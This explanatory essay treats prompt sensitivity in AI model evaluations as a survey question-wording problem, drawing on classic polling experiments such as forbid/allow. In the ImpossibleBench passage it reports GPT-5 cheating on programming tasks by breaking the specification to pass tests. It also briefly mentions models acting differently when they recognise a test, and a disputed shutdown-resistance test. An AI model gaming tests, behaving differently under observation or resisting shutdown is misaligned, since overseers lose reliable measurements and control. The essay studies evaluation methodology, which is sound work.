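# Prompt sensitivity in AI evaluations as a question-wording problem

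## Why the phrasing of a test matters, and what survey research offers

Companies, researchers and governments test AI language models by giving them written questions or tasks and scoring the responses. The scores depend partly on how the test is worded, just as poll results do. Survey researchers have run experiments on question wording since the 1940s and have methods for finding out how much a different wording would have changed a result. Most of these methods can be adapted to tests of AI models.

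Rewording a simple instruction about length can change how often a model follows it by more than 40 percentage points. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 short requests, each with a required answer length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and used a program to count the words in the replies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced the right length 80.7% of the time when the instruction read "Answer using exactly N words", but only 35.7% of the time when it read "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Anthropic's smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 49.3% with the first wording to 5.0% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N", although Opus did slightly better with that wording (83.0%) than with the first.

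Random variation between runs is too small to explain such gaps. Averaged over eleven models, two separate runs of the plain instruction gave 49.5% and 49.2%. The rule was also clear to people. Five annotators all took both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words" to require exactly N words, but the eleven models complied with the second wording 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain instruction.

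### Wordings, items and kinds of test

The *prompt* is all the text a model receives before it answers or acts, including instructions, the question and the answer format. An *item* is one question or task in a test, considered apart from the words that express it, and a *wording* is one phrasing and layout of an item. A *wording effect* is the difference in results between two wordings intended to ask the same thing. *Prompt sensitivity* is the tendency of a model's answers or scores to change with the wording. Measuring prompt sensitivity also requires knowing the *noise floor*, which is how much results differ when the same wording is run again.

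It is not always obvious whether an edit produces a new wording or a new item. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of AI agents that shop for a user, separates the two. A set of 24 paraphrases rewords the user's standing instruction without changing its meaning, while a separate set of five instructions changes how much freedom the agent has, from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match". An agent that buys more freely when told to "just buy the best match" is following its instructions, but one whose purchases vary across the 24 paraphrases by more than the noise floor is showing prompt sensitivity.

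The distinction matters most for *propensity evaluations*, which test what a model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it cheats when cheating is easy. The other main kind of test, the *capability evaluation*, measures what a model can do when it tries, such as solve a mathematics problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a propensity evaluation built from programming tasks whose automatic checks contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by breaking the specification. On one set of tasks, the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 ranged from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest of four prompts. The four prompts made no statistically significant difference to performance on the ordinary version of the same tasks.

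Those 91 points reflect a change in the instructions, so they should not be counted as a wording effect. The loosest prompt told the model to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, which gave it new information about what the user wanted and so made the prompt a different item. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other agent tests. Minor changes, such as phrasing the user's instructions differently, had practically no influence on unsanctioned behaviour, while changes relevant to the task, such as instructions about when to escalate a problem, had large effects. Prompt sensitivity therefore needs to be measured for each test, since the word-count results do not show that every score is equally sensitive to wording.

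### How a person answers, and what carries over to a model

In a 2010 handbook chapter on questionnaire design, the survey methodologists Jon Krosnick and Stanley Presser describe four steps in answering a question. The respondent interprets it, searches memory for relevant information, forms a judgment from what comes to mind, and chooses a response that expresses that judgment. In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest examining language models with a similar sequence, but warn against treating models as human. Some of the steps transfer to models much better than others.

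Interpreting a survey question has a plausible counterpart in models, whose output depends on which task the text appears to set. An ambiguous prompt can set more than one task, and the output alone may not reveal which reading the model used. Under the wording "Use no word count except N", 9.3% of the replies that Zhan and colleagues collected had at most two words, compared with 0.5% under the plain instruction. When asked for five words on the chemical symbol for gold, GPT-5.5 returned "Au". It may have read the instruction in an unintended way or lost track of the length rule.

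The role of memory in answering survey questions carries over partly to models. Models store a lot of factual information from training, and a prompt can make a given fact easier or harder to recover. But many survey questions ask people about their own past, such as how often they saw a doctor last year, and a model has no comparable past to recall.

The judgment step is more doubtful. Some models write out intermediate reasoning, which at least resembles weighing considerations. But on questions of opinion, a model may have no settled view for that reasoning to reach. Models learn from text written by many people, and Ma and colleagues take up the description of a model as "a superposition of perspectives", any of which a prompt can bring out. If that is right, a change of wording may select a different perspective, whereas in a person it would distort the report of a view they already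 hold.

The survey concept of choosing a response applies well to models, but it adds a difficulty that pollsters don't face. Many multiple-choice tests are scored by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and so on as its first piece of output and taking the highest, instead of using its written answer. Ma and colleagues cite work in which this method disagreed with the written answer more than half the time for some small models. The result can therefore depend on how the response is recorded, even when the wording of the question stays the same.

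Krosnick also argues that people take shortcuts when they find a question hard or do not care much about it. They skip or shorten some of the steps and settle for an answer that seems good enough, which he calls satisficing. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) draws a parallel with models that respond to superficial cues in a prompt. The parallel works as a description of the errors but is weaker as an explanation, because boredom and the wish to get off the telephone have no clear equivalent in a model. A remedy aimed at those motives, such as a shorter questionnaire, may therefore not help.

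| Survey problem | In a poll | In an AI test | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order | People favour options near the start or end of a list | Models favour certain positions or labels, such as "A" | Close in effect, probably different in cause |
| Agreement bias | Some people agree with whatever statement they hear | Models endorse what the user asserts | Partial: the model may be reacting to the user's confidence |
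| "Don't know" and refusal | People lack an opinion or decline to share it | Models decline, hedge or give no usable option | Partial: a refusal may reflect the developer's training policy |
| Social desirability | People shade answers towards what looks good | *Evaluation awareness*: a model recognises that it is probably being tested, and may act differently | Loose: closer to subjects who guess an experiment's purpose |

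The order of the answer options can matter more than the wording of the question. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) changed prompts in seven ways and measured how often models from four families gave their most common answer. The average was 0.913 across paraphrases and 0.407 when the options were reordered. Reordering gave 0.485 even on factual questions, which is surprisingly low for models that usually know many of the answers, so the exact size of the effect should be treated with some caution.

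A remedy for agreement bias can have unintended effects. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models respond to confident assertions around African-language content, an instruction to "verify independently" made models less likely on average to choose the answer suggested in the prompt, but it also raised the extra effect of an assertive tone from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points. A tester who added the instruction to every prompt as a neutral safeguard would have changed what the test measured.

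### Split ballots, pretests and corrections

A *split-ballot design* assigns wordings at random to comparable groups and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. American pollsters were using the method by the early 1940s to compare questions about "forbidding" and "allowing" the same thing. In an AI test, the groups can be test items or repeated runs instead of people. The design shows how much results differ between two wordings, but not which wording, if either, comes closer to measuring what the tester wanted to know.

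In a *cognitive pretest*, held before the main study, an interviewer asks a few people to think aloud as they answer, or to restate the question in their own words. The researcher then rewrites whatever they misunderstand. A tester can also ask a model to restate a prompt, or read its written reasoning. This is useful when bad behaviour might be a misreading, which was the main point of dispute over one test of whether models resist shutdown. However, the restatement is a response to another prompt and may not reflect how the model handled the original. The word-count experiment, in which the annotators were unanimous, shows that checking with human readers does not solve this either.

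A *correction for wording* is an adjustment made to the results or built into the questionnaire. Survey designers counter agreement bias by writing half the statements so that agreeing indicates a trait and half so that disagreeing does. They can also subtract each person's average level of agreement from that person's answers. The usual correction for models is to average over paraphrases. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each question from the World Values Survey, an international poll about beliefs, and merged the answers into one distribution per question. Its results sometimes shifted with details as small as the capital letter in "God". Averaging reduces the effect of such details, but it doesn't correct a bias that all the paraphrases share, such as one caused by listing the answers in the same order every time.

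### Three numbers that a test might be after

Advice about wording is hard to give until the tester has chosen a *target quantity*, the number that the evaluation is meant to estimate. Write *s*(*w*) for a model's score under wording *w*. There are at least three candidates:

- the average of *s*(*w*) over the wordings that people would ordinarily use;
- the value *s*(*w*₀) for the one wording *w*₀ that a particular product will contain;
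- the maximum of *s*(*w*) over all possible wordings.

*State of What Art?* (2024), in which Moran Mizrahi and colleagues call for testing with many prompts, defines an average and a maximum score over a set of instruction templates and recommends them for different users. The average suits a developer describing a new model to the public, while the maximum suits someone building an application, who can pick the best template and keep using it. That template may have scored highest partly by luck, so the builder should confirm the result on fresh examples. Once the builder has settled on a template, only the score under that template is relevant.

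These quantities differ widely in the word-count data, and none of them is the true score for following a length rule. In one panel of six wordings, the eleven models complied between 18.7% and 49.2% of the time, depending on the wording. The average was 32.0%, and the plain instruction produced the highest rate. A company whose product told models to "Avoid an answer with a word count different from N" should have expected 25.2%.

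They also require different work. To estimate an average, a tester needs a broad and fair selection of wordings, which is hard to put together. In another panel that Zhan and colleagues ran with the same rule and the same eleven models, six partly different wordings averaged 42.5%. The ten-point difference comes almost entirely from the choice of phrasings, and the panel with the lower average was full of constructions that few users would write. A tester who is measuring a deployed wording has no selection to make and can better spend the effort running that exact text many times on realistic items. For a maximum, the selection doesn't need to be fair. One successful wording is enough, and the best of six is only a lower limit, because a seventh might do better. People who test for dangerous capabilities usually need the maximum, so they put their effort into *elicitation*, the attempt to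 get a model to show the most it can do.

Propensity evaluations need the same choice, and their headline figures are easy to misread without it. Zhong and colleagues refined their prompts to keep cheating low before comparing models. On a harder set of software tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under their strict prompt and 66% under a looser one. The 54% is an estimate of how often the model cheats despite clear guidance. That is reasonable to measure, but 54% is not a typical rate across the instructions that programmers give.

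### One model is not a sample of people

The comparison with polling is weakest on who is answering. A pollster typically asks many people one version of a question each, and the main statistical uncertainty comes from which people were sampled. An evaluator usually questions a single model many times and can erase its memory between questions.

Comparing wordings is in one respect easier with a model than with people. A person who has just answered one version of a question will remember it when asked the next, so pollsters need a separate group for each version. A model with a cleared context can answer every item in every wording, and the tester can compare the results item by item.

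People misread a question in different ways, and some of their errors cancel out across a large sample, but a single model's quirk recurs on every run. Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 5.0% rests on 300 replies. Another 3,000 replies to the same wording would make that estimate more precise, but they would not show how the model scores on other phrasings.

Having the model play many different people does not solve this problem. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) had models answer as shoppers with various ages, jobs and incomes. They split 50 phrasings of a wish to buy sneakers into two halves and tested for a difference in the shoppers' interest. Both halves described the same product, so a standard test should have reported a difference about 5% of the time. In some set-ups, two common tests did so more than 80% of the time. These tests assume that the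 shoppers' answers are independent, but a given phrasing tended to push many of them in the same direction. Helm and Priebe's alternative averages the shoppers' answers to each phrasing and treats each average as a single observation, which brings the false positive rate back to about the intended level.

Pollsters who want to follow a trend keep a question's wording fixed for years, because any bias in it should stay roughly constant and cancel out when they compare results. Testers make the same assumption when they rank models with one fixed prompt, but it fails if the wording affects each model differently. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the plain instruction with "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the pairs of models that had a clear order under both wordings changed places. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth of eleven, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third.

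## The forbid and allow experiment in opinion polling

In the best-known experiment on question wording, the American pollster Elmo Roper tested two questions about free speech in 1940. Donald Rugg published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* the following year. Interviewers asked a randomly chosen half of the sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" They asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Kathy Frankovic, a pollster at CBS News, recounts in *Forbid Or Allow?* that 75% of the first half were against allowing the speeches, but only 54% of the second half were in favour of forbidding them. The two figures should have been about equal, because anyone who would not allow such speeches ought to be willing to forbid them.

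These percentages appear to leave out people who answered "don't know". Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), an essay on a later book about such experiments, gives the share who would allow the speeches as 25%, which adds up to 100% with the 75%.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1974 and twice in 1976, and report the results in their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become much more tolerant by then. Nearly 80% were against forbidding the speeches, but only about 55% were in favour of allowing them. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) reports another repetition from December 1983, again with a large gap. The table shows these results alongside two experiments on other subjects from the General Social Survey, a long-running American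 survey.

| US survey | Subject | Would not allow | Would forbid | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Speeches against democracy | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| 1974–76 | Speeches against democracy | about 45% | just over 20% | about 25 |
| 1983 | Speeches against democracy | 37.2% | 18.6% | 18.6 |
| 1989 | Marriage between black and white people | 32% | 19% | 13 |
| 1989 | A speech by an admitted communist | 35% | 34% | 1 |

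A pollster who used the same verb in both surveys, whether "forbid" or "allow", would have found that the share giving the strict answer fell by 30 points or slightly more between 1940 and the mid-1970s. Changing verbs between surveys would have made the comparison invalid. Asking about allowing in 1940 and forbidding in 1976 would have shown a fall of more than 50 points, and the reverse switch would have shown a fall of about 9.

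### What random assignment proves

Random halves of a sample can still differ by chance in age, politics or anything else that affects tolerance, but statisticians can calculate the likely size of such differences. In the 1983 survey, 261 people answered the "allow" question and 242 the "forbid" question. If the verb had made no difference, a gap of more than 8 points would have occurred only about one time in twenty. The gap of 18.6 points is therefore good evidence of a wording effect. The size of the effect is less certain because the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 26 points.

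The gap is also a net figure. Each person answered only one version, so the experiment cannot identify who would have answered the other version differently. If some people were stricter under "forbid", more than 18.6% of the public must have been sensitive to the verb.

The experiment also does not show whether 37% or 19% is closer to the truth. In *The Science of Asking Questions*, a review of research on questionnaires, Schaeffer and Presser (2003) note that for many design choices the literature shows only that the alternatives lead to different results, often without identifying which is best "or even clearly specifying what best means". Researchers can sometimes check reports of behaviour against records, such as official lists of who voted, but no such record exists for opinions about speeches against democracy.

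### Why "not allow" and "forbid" differ

Rugg thought that the word "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent" (quoted in Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask*). If he was right, some people dislike the speeches but dislike the sound of a ban even more.

Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, offered a different explanation. They argued that indifferent people do not want to endorse either a ban or permission, so they say no to both questions. Rugg's figures would result if 25% of the public wanted to allow the speeches, 54% wanted to forbid them and 21% were indifferent. With the indifferent people included, 75% would say no to allowing the speeches and 46% would say no to forbidding them. Hippler and Schwarz found support for this explanation in four experiments with 1,008 German adults.

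If indifference is the cause, the gap should be small among people with firm opinions. Krosnick and Schuman tested this by asking respondents how certain they were or how strongly they felt. In 1983 the gap was 17.0 points among people who were very certain and 18.9 points among those who found the issue difficult. When Krosnick and Schuman repeated the experiment in April 1984 with a five-point answer scale, the gap was 21.7 points among people with stronger feelings and practically zero among the rest, the reverse of the prediction. They ran 31 such tests on several kinds of wording effects, and in 16 of them people with firmer opinions showed the larger effect. The clearest exception was offering a middle option, which attracted people with weaker opinions more.

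Bregje Holleman combined all the forbid/allow experiments since 1940 in a meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), and reached a somewhat different view. The size of the gap depended partly on how complex the issue was, which she took as a sign that strength of opinion does matter. The two findings may be compatible if people are poor judges of how settled their own opinions are.

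Holleman (1999) also tested whether the two verbs measure different attitudes, in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*. She compared the correlations between answers to questions about the environment and about ethnic groups, and concluded that forbid and allow questions measure the same attitude, but that people translate it into "yes" or "no" differently depending on the verb. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes a later version of this idea, in which people need a stronger reason to say yes to a ban. The two questions are then like two exams on the same subject with different pass marks, so it makes little sense to ask which pass rate is the true one.

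"Forbid" may still be a cleaner measure than "allow". In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Holleman reports ten experiments on how people understand the answers. The extreme sound of "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" explained only part of the gap between the two wordings. Answers to "allow" questions also had less well-defined meanings, so people who gave the same answer could mean different things by it. The split ballot alone could not have shown this, because it doesn't test what people mean by their answers.

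Agreement bias cannot explain the gap, because a habit of saying yes would have raised the share in favour of forbidding the speeches and lowered the share against allowing them, narrowing or reversing the gap. The reluctance to say yes to "forbid" resembles a more general pattern. Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues write in *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?* that people are more likely to reject "This book is bad" than to accept "This book is good".

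### Agreement bias and answer order

Agreement bias does have a large effect on other questions. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, puts the average effect at about 10 percentage points. In ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while 42% disagreed with its opposite. In seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its opposite, and 10% disagreed with both. The bias also affects factual questions, with people scoring better on true/false items when the correct answer is "true".

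Krosnick and Schuman measured the effect by asking a question about crime in two forms. Some respondents had to agree or disagree that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, and others had to choose between the two. The agree/disagree form raised the share who blamed individuals by 12.4 to 24.3 percentage points in four comparisons.

Researchers can easily overcount agreement bias, however. Schuman and Presser called their chapter on it "The Acquiescence Quagmire", as Effortmark notes, because the evidence was less clear than they had expected. One earlier study had asked people about two statements, that it is hardly fair to bring children into the world and that today's children have a wonderful future, and treated contradictory answers as a sign of the bias. But a person can reasonably disagree with both, and two statements make a fair test only if they are true opposites.

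The order of the answers also matters. In late 1982 Krosnick and Schuman asked Americans whether the country would run out of oil in about 15 years or still have plenty in 25. When interviewers read the pessimistic answer first, 15% chose it, compared with 28% when they read it last. In a 1983 repeat, the difference was smaller, at 9.5 points.

The direction of the effect depends on whether people read the options or hear them. Krosnick found that when respondents read a list of unordered options, every study with an order effect favoured the early ones. When an interviewer read the list aloud, nearly all the effects favoured the late ones. On rating scales, such as those from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the effects mostly favoured the early options, even in two studies where interviewers read them aloud. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues found that interviewers' pauses within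 and between sentences help explain why only some kinds of question favour the last option.

### Satisficing

Krosnick attributes both biases to satisficing (settling for an acceptable answer instead of the best one), a term he took from the economist Herbert Simon. In the weak form, respondents go through all the steps of answering but do each one carelessly. In the strong form, they skip searching their memory and forming a judgment, and pick an answer that looks reasonable from the wording alone.

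Weak satisficing would produce agreement bias because people who evaluate a statement usually begin by looking for reasons to agree with it, so someone who stops early has found mostly reasons in favour. Stopping early would also produce order effects in a written list, since a person who thinks of a reason to choose the first or second option may never seriously consider the fifth. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each new option interrupts thought about the previous one, and the last gets the most attention because a pause follows it.

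According to Krosnick, three conditions make satisficing more likely:

- the task is hard, for example because the words are unfamiliar or the interviewer reads quickly;
- the respondent has little ability to do it, including little practice in thinking about the topic;
- the respondent has little motivation, perhaps from fatigue or because the survey seems pointless.

The evidence is fairly good for difficulty and ability. Agreement bias is more common when questions are difficult and among people with weaker cognitive skills, who also tend to show stronger order effects. The evidence on motivation is more mixed. Tired people agree more, as the theory predicts, but Krosnick and Schuman found that neither agreement bias nor order effects were stronger among people who considered the topic unimportant. Order effects in rating scales were also no stronger late in a questionnaire, when people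 should be more tired.

Some psychologists attribute agreement bias to an agreeable personality, and some sociologists attribute it to deference towards interviewers of higher status. People's tendency to agree is fairly stable over a month, with a correlation of about 0.75, but the correlation falls to about 0.35 over four years, which is too low for a fixed personality trait to be the whole explanation. About half the studies of social status found no link with agreement. Satisficing explains more of the evidence than either of these explanations, but the weak results for motivation suggest that it is incomplete.

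### Balancing, rotating and averaging

One way to reduce bias is to mention both sides of an issue. Adding "or oppose" to "Would you favour" makes almost no difference, because people already understand that they can say no. Adding an argument for the other side changes answers more. Krosnick and Schuman report that support for requiring a police permit to buy a gun was between 0.7 and 8.2 points lower when the question mentioned the rights of gun owners. For compulsory union membership, a counterargument made a difference of 5.9 to 12.4 points. But a counterargument gives the respondent a reason as well as a choice, so the new version is arguably a different question, not a rewording.

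Survey designers can also avoid agreement bias by replacing an agree/disagree question with a choice between two opposing statements. The order of the statements may affect the answers, so a computer shuffles them for each respondent. Neither statement then benefits from its position in the overall results.

Rotating the order of the answers gives each the same advantage from its position, but it doesn't reveal what people would have said without that advantage. In the oil survey, half the sample heard each order, so the combined result was about 21% for the pessimistic answer. Suppose the 13% who made up the difference between the two orders chose whichever answer they heard last. Rotation would split them equally between the two answers, but the data don't show whether they would have split equally if they had thought harder.

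Averaging over several wordings has the same limitation. Rugg's two results average 64.5% if the two verbs get equal weight, but two "forbid" questions and one "allow" question would have given 61%. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, concluded that combining several items into an index does not adequately solve the problem. They also found that changing the tone of a word can alter the apparent link between an opinion and education. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every group's result would not correct for that, because the effect of the wording differs between groups.

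### Separating the trait from the method

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more ambitious approach, the *multitrait-multimethod design*, in which researchers measure several traits and use several methods for each. They might ask how satisfied people are with the economy, the government and the health service, and present each question as an agree/disagree statement, a 0-to-10 scale and a list of labelled answers. If satisfaction with the economy and with the government are more closely correlated when both questions use the 0-to-10 scale than when they use different formats, the shared format probably accounts for some of the correlation.

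Later researchers turned the idea into a statistical model. In a version that Willem Saris and Frank Andrews set out in 1991, three coefficients between 0 and 1 describe each question:

- *r* is the reliability coefficient, and *r*² is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error;
- *v* is the validity coefficient, and *v*² is the share of the non-random variation that comes from the trait;
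- *m* is the method coefficient, and *m*² is the share of the non-random variation that comes from the method, so that *v*² + *m*² = 1.

Write ρ for the true correlation between two traits. If the researcher measures both with the same method, the model predicts this correlation between the answers:

observed correlation = *r*₁*v*₁ρ*v*₂*r*₂ + *r*₁*m*₁*m*₂*r*₂

The part before the plus sign is the true correlation, weakened by random error and by the method. The part after it is the correlation added because people respond to the same method similarly on both questions.

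Suppose the true correlation is 0.20 and *r* and *v* are both 0.9 for each question. Then *m*² is 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. The part due to the traits is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.20 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.13, and the part due to the method is 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.9, or about 0.15. The researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.29. If the questions used two methods with unrelated effects, the method part would disappear and the observed correlation would be 0.13. Two unrelated traits would still show a correlation of 0.15 if they shared the method.

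Shared method effects commonly arise when respondents give every object in a list the same rating. Krosnick calls this strong satisficing, and it becomes more common towards the end of a questionnaire. Ratings on the same scale also become more positively correlated when they come later, although respondents' views have presumably not changed during the questionnaire.

Three traits and three methods give nine questions, with 36 correlations between them. The model has 21 unknowns (nine reliabilities, nine validities and three true correlations), so a computer can estimate them all. The estimates depend on the assumption that method effects are unrelated to one another and to the traits. People must also answer essentially the same question several times, and they may remember their earlier answers. As a remedy, Saris and two colleagues proposed in 2004 combining the design with a split ballot,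 in which each randomly chosen group answers only some of the forms.

Even a perfect estimate of these coefficients would not show what percentage of the public opposes allowing the speeches. Adding the same amount to everyone's answer leaves every correlation unchanged, so the model cannot detect a bias that affects all respondents equally. Holleman could therefore find that "forbid" and "allow" measure the same attitude even though they produce very different percentages.

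### The limits that pollsters accept

A wording effect found with one question may not appear with another. The forbid/allow gap was 13 points for interracial marriage in 1989 and 1 point for a speech by an admitted communist. Schuman and Presser found the gap for cigarette advertising on television, but found no difference between questions that used "abortion" and "ending a pregnancy", terms that also seem to differ in tone. Holleman's meta-analysis found a fairly large average effect across all the forbid/allow experiments, with a "huge variance" in the size of the effect.

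Wording effects can also fade. CBS News and The New York Times asked Americans whether the war in Iraq had been worth the costs. The question described the outcome as "removing Saddam Hussein from power" for half of the sample and as "the result of the war" for the other half. Early in the war, more people said it was worth the costs when the question mentioned Saddam Hussein, but by 2007 the difference was small or not statistically significant. Frankovic writes that double-digit differences like Rugg's are the exception. The famous experiments therefore make polls look less stable than they are, partly because researchers keep repeating the ones that worked.

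They also accept that no wording is neutral, although one may suit a purpose better than another. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, writes that to predict a referendum he would try to match its wording. In 2018 the Swiss canton of St Gallen voted on covering the face in public, which the media called a vote on a "burka ban". The wording on the ballot paper was the right one for a pollster predicting the result, even if a question about allowing face coverings might have produced different answers.

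When there is no ballot paper to copy, Schuman recommends judgment. He warns against both "survey fundamentalism", which is taking the percentages as a literal picture of public opinion, and "survey cynicism", which is dismissing them because clever wording can supposedly produce any result. He had to avoid both when the Michigan Society for Medical Research asked his survey centre to measure support for using animals from pounds in research. Schuman agreed on condition that an opponent of the practice helped write the questionnaire. The two sides settled all but two of their disagreements over wording, and for each of those he ran a split ballot with both preferred versions. The wording made little difference in one case but clearly affected the results in the other, and the two sides had to decide how to interpret and report them.

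## Survey questions put to language models in several wordings

Researchers often give language models questionnaires designed for people, to find out what values the models express or to use their answers in place of human ones. Pollsters' knowledge of wording effects would apply directly to models if models reacted to wording as people do, but the evidence so far suggests only a partial resemblance. Models react to many of the changes that affect people, though not always in the same direction, and they also react to spelling mistakes that people are thought to ignore.

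### Five human biases and three kinds of spelling mistake

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They took opinion questions from the American Trends Panel, a survey run by the Pew Research Center, and wrote a second version of each to trigger one of five biases known from polling:

- agreement bias, with questions that begin "Wouldn't you agree that";
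- the difference between allowing and forbidding;
- answer order, with the options reversed;
- the effect of adding or removing a middle option;
- the effect of adding "don't know" to a scale that already has a middle option.

As a control, they also misspelled the questions in three ways: replacing letters at random, swapping letters within a word, and scrambling all but a word's first and last letters. Earlier research suggested that people understand text despite such mistakes. A model that resembled people would therefore react to the five biases but not to the misspellings.

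Each of the nine models answered every version of a question 50 times, and none matched people on all five biases. Meta's Llama 2 70B came closest, moving in the expected direction on four. All nine models shifted significantly in response to at least some misspellings. On agreement bias, six models moved significantly in the human direction, by between 2 and 19 percentage points, while one moved 12 points the other way.

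Meta released Llama 2 as a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model, trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Tjuatja and colleagues compared the two at three sizes. The base models reacted significantly in 14 of 15 tests of the human biases, and the chat models in only 7. The middle option was an exception, since it affected all three chat models more than their base versions. Misspellings usually affected the chat model more, in 21 of 27 comparisons, and its reactions were 68% larger on average. For example, scrambled letters in the agreement questions shifted the smallest base model's answers by 4.5 points and its chat version's by 12.0. Three pairs from one model family are too few to show that chat training generally has these effects.

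The allow/forbid results are hard to interpret. The three base models appeared to shift by 42 to 60 points in the opposite direction to people. But the measure is the share of "no" answers to the original question minus the share of "no" answers to the changed one, and in the example the paper prints, "no" has opposite meanings in the two versions. If the other questions were similar, the measure mostly reflects the respondent's opinion, and a model that consistently favoured allowing things would get a large negative score without any wording effect. The same formula gives plus 29 points for the 1940 American poll on speeches against democracy and about minus 35 for the mid-1970s polls, although the gap between the two verbs was similar in both periods.

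Tjuatja and colleagues also expected a model to be less sensitive to wording on questions where its answers hardly varied, as people with firm opinions are supposed to be. They found no consistent link and counted this as another difference from people. But Krosnick and Schuman had found that people with firmer opinions were often just as sensitive to wording, so models and people may be alike on this point.

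A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Tjuatja and colleagues surveyed no people themselves. They took the human results from earlier studies that used other questions. They also had to leave out GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, because it gave a usable answer only about 21 times in 50. It often began "As a language model" instead of choosing an option.

### World Values Survey questions in twelve versions

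Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, ran a larger test with newer models. They changed 62 questions from the World Values Survey in ten ways, including typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases, reversed options and a paraphrase combined with reversed options. One of these changes needed two versions, so each question had twelve versions including the original. Each of nine models answered every version 25 times, giving 167,400 answers (9 × 62 × 12 × 25).

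The main measure was the share of questions on which a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as under the original wording. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched its original distribution on 69% of questions when the options were in reverse order, 55% when the questions were paraphrased, and 24% when both changes applied. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, did not exceed 13% under any change.

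Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, but their measure also penalises ordinary random variation. If a model chose between two options with equal probability, two sets of 25 answers to the identical question would match exactly only about 11% of the time. The study did not run the original wording a second time, which would have shown how much the answers differed by chance. The small Llama models' answers varied most from run to run, so their low scores may reflect randomness as much as wording. Mistral 7B has a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, but its answers varied very little. When the options were reversed, it matched its original answers on 68% of questions, compared with 50% for the larger model.

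The results on answer order are more informative because all the models shifted in the same direction. All nine chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase was between 5% and 189% for eight of them, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the option more than 20 times as often. Although the models received written text, they behaved more like people who hear a list read aloud than people who read it. The pause after the last option helps explain the effect in listeners, but models have no obvious equivalent.

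Other studies disagree about the direction of the bias. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs*, a summary of a project that tested 43 models on questions from the US Census Bureau, reports a preference for answers labeled "A". *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed. It also cites evidence that a model's preference for particular labels matters more than its preference for particular positions.

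A preference for the last position is easy to confuse with a preference for high numbers. Rupprecht and colleagues write that they renumbered the options after reversing them, but their printed example shows each option keeping its original number. If they did renumber them, an option that moved from first to last also changed from 1 to the highest number on the scale, so the two preferences would look the same. A tester can separate them by moving the labels and the options independently.

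The answer options can also determine whether a model gives an opinion at all. On questions about elections, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose "don't know" or gave no valid answer 91.3% of the time. When Rupprecht and colleagues removed the "don't know" option, it gave a substantive answer every time, so the earlier non-answers do not show a firm restriction on the subject.

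### Giving people the same instructions

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) compared people and models more directly by giving both the same changed instructions. The human part of the study used two tasks: rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it. Each task had a base instruction and nine variants. As in a split ballot, each annotator saw only one version, and ten people labelled each text under each version. Five models labelled the same texts 100 times per version.

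Li and colleagues measured how much the answers under each variant differed from those under the base instruction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models.

These averages do not show that people are more sensitive to wording. Two groups of ten people will differ by chance even if they read identical instructions, while two samples of 100 answers will differ much less. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not give the base instruction to a second group of people, which would have measured how much groups differ by chance.

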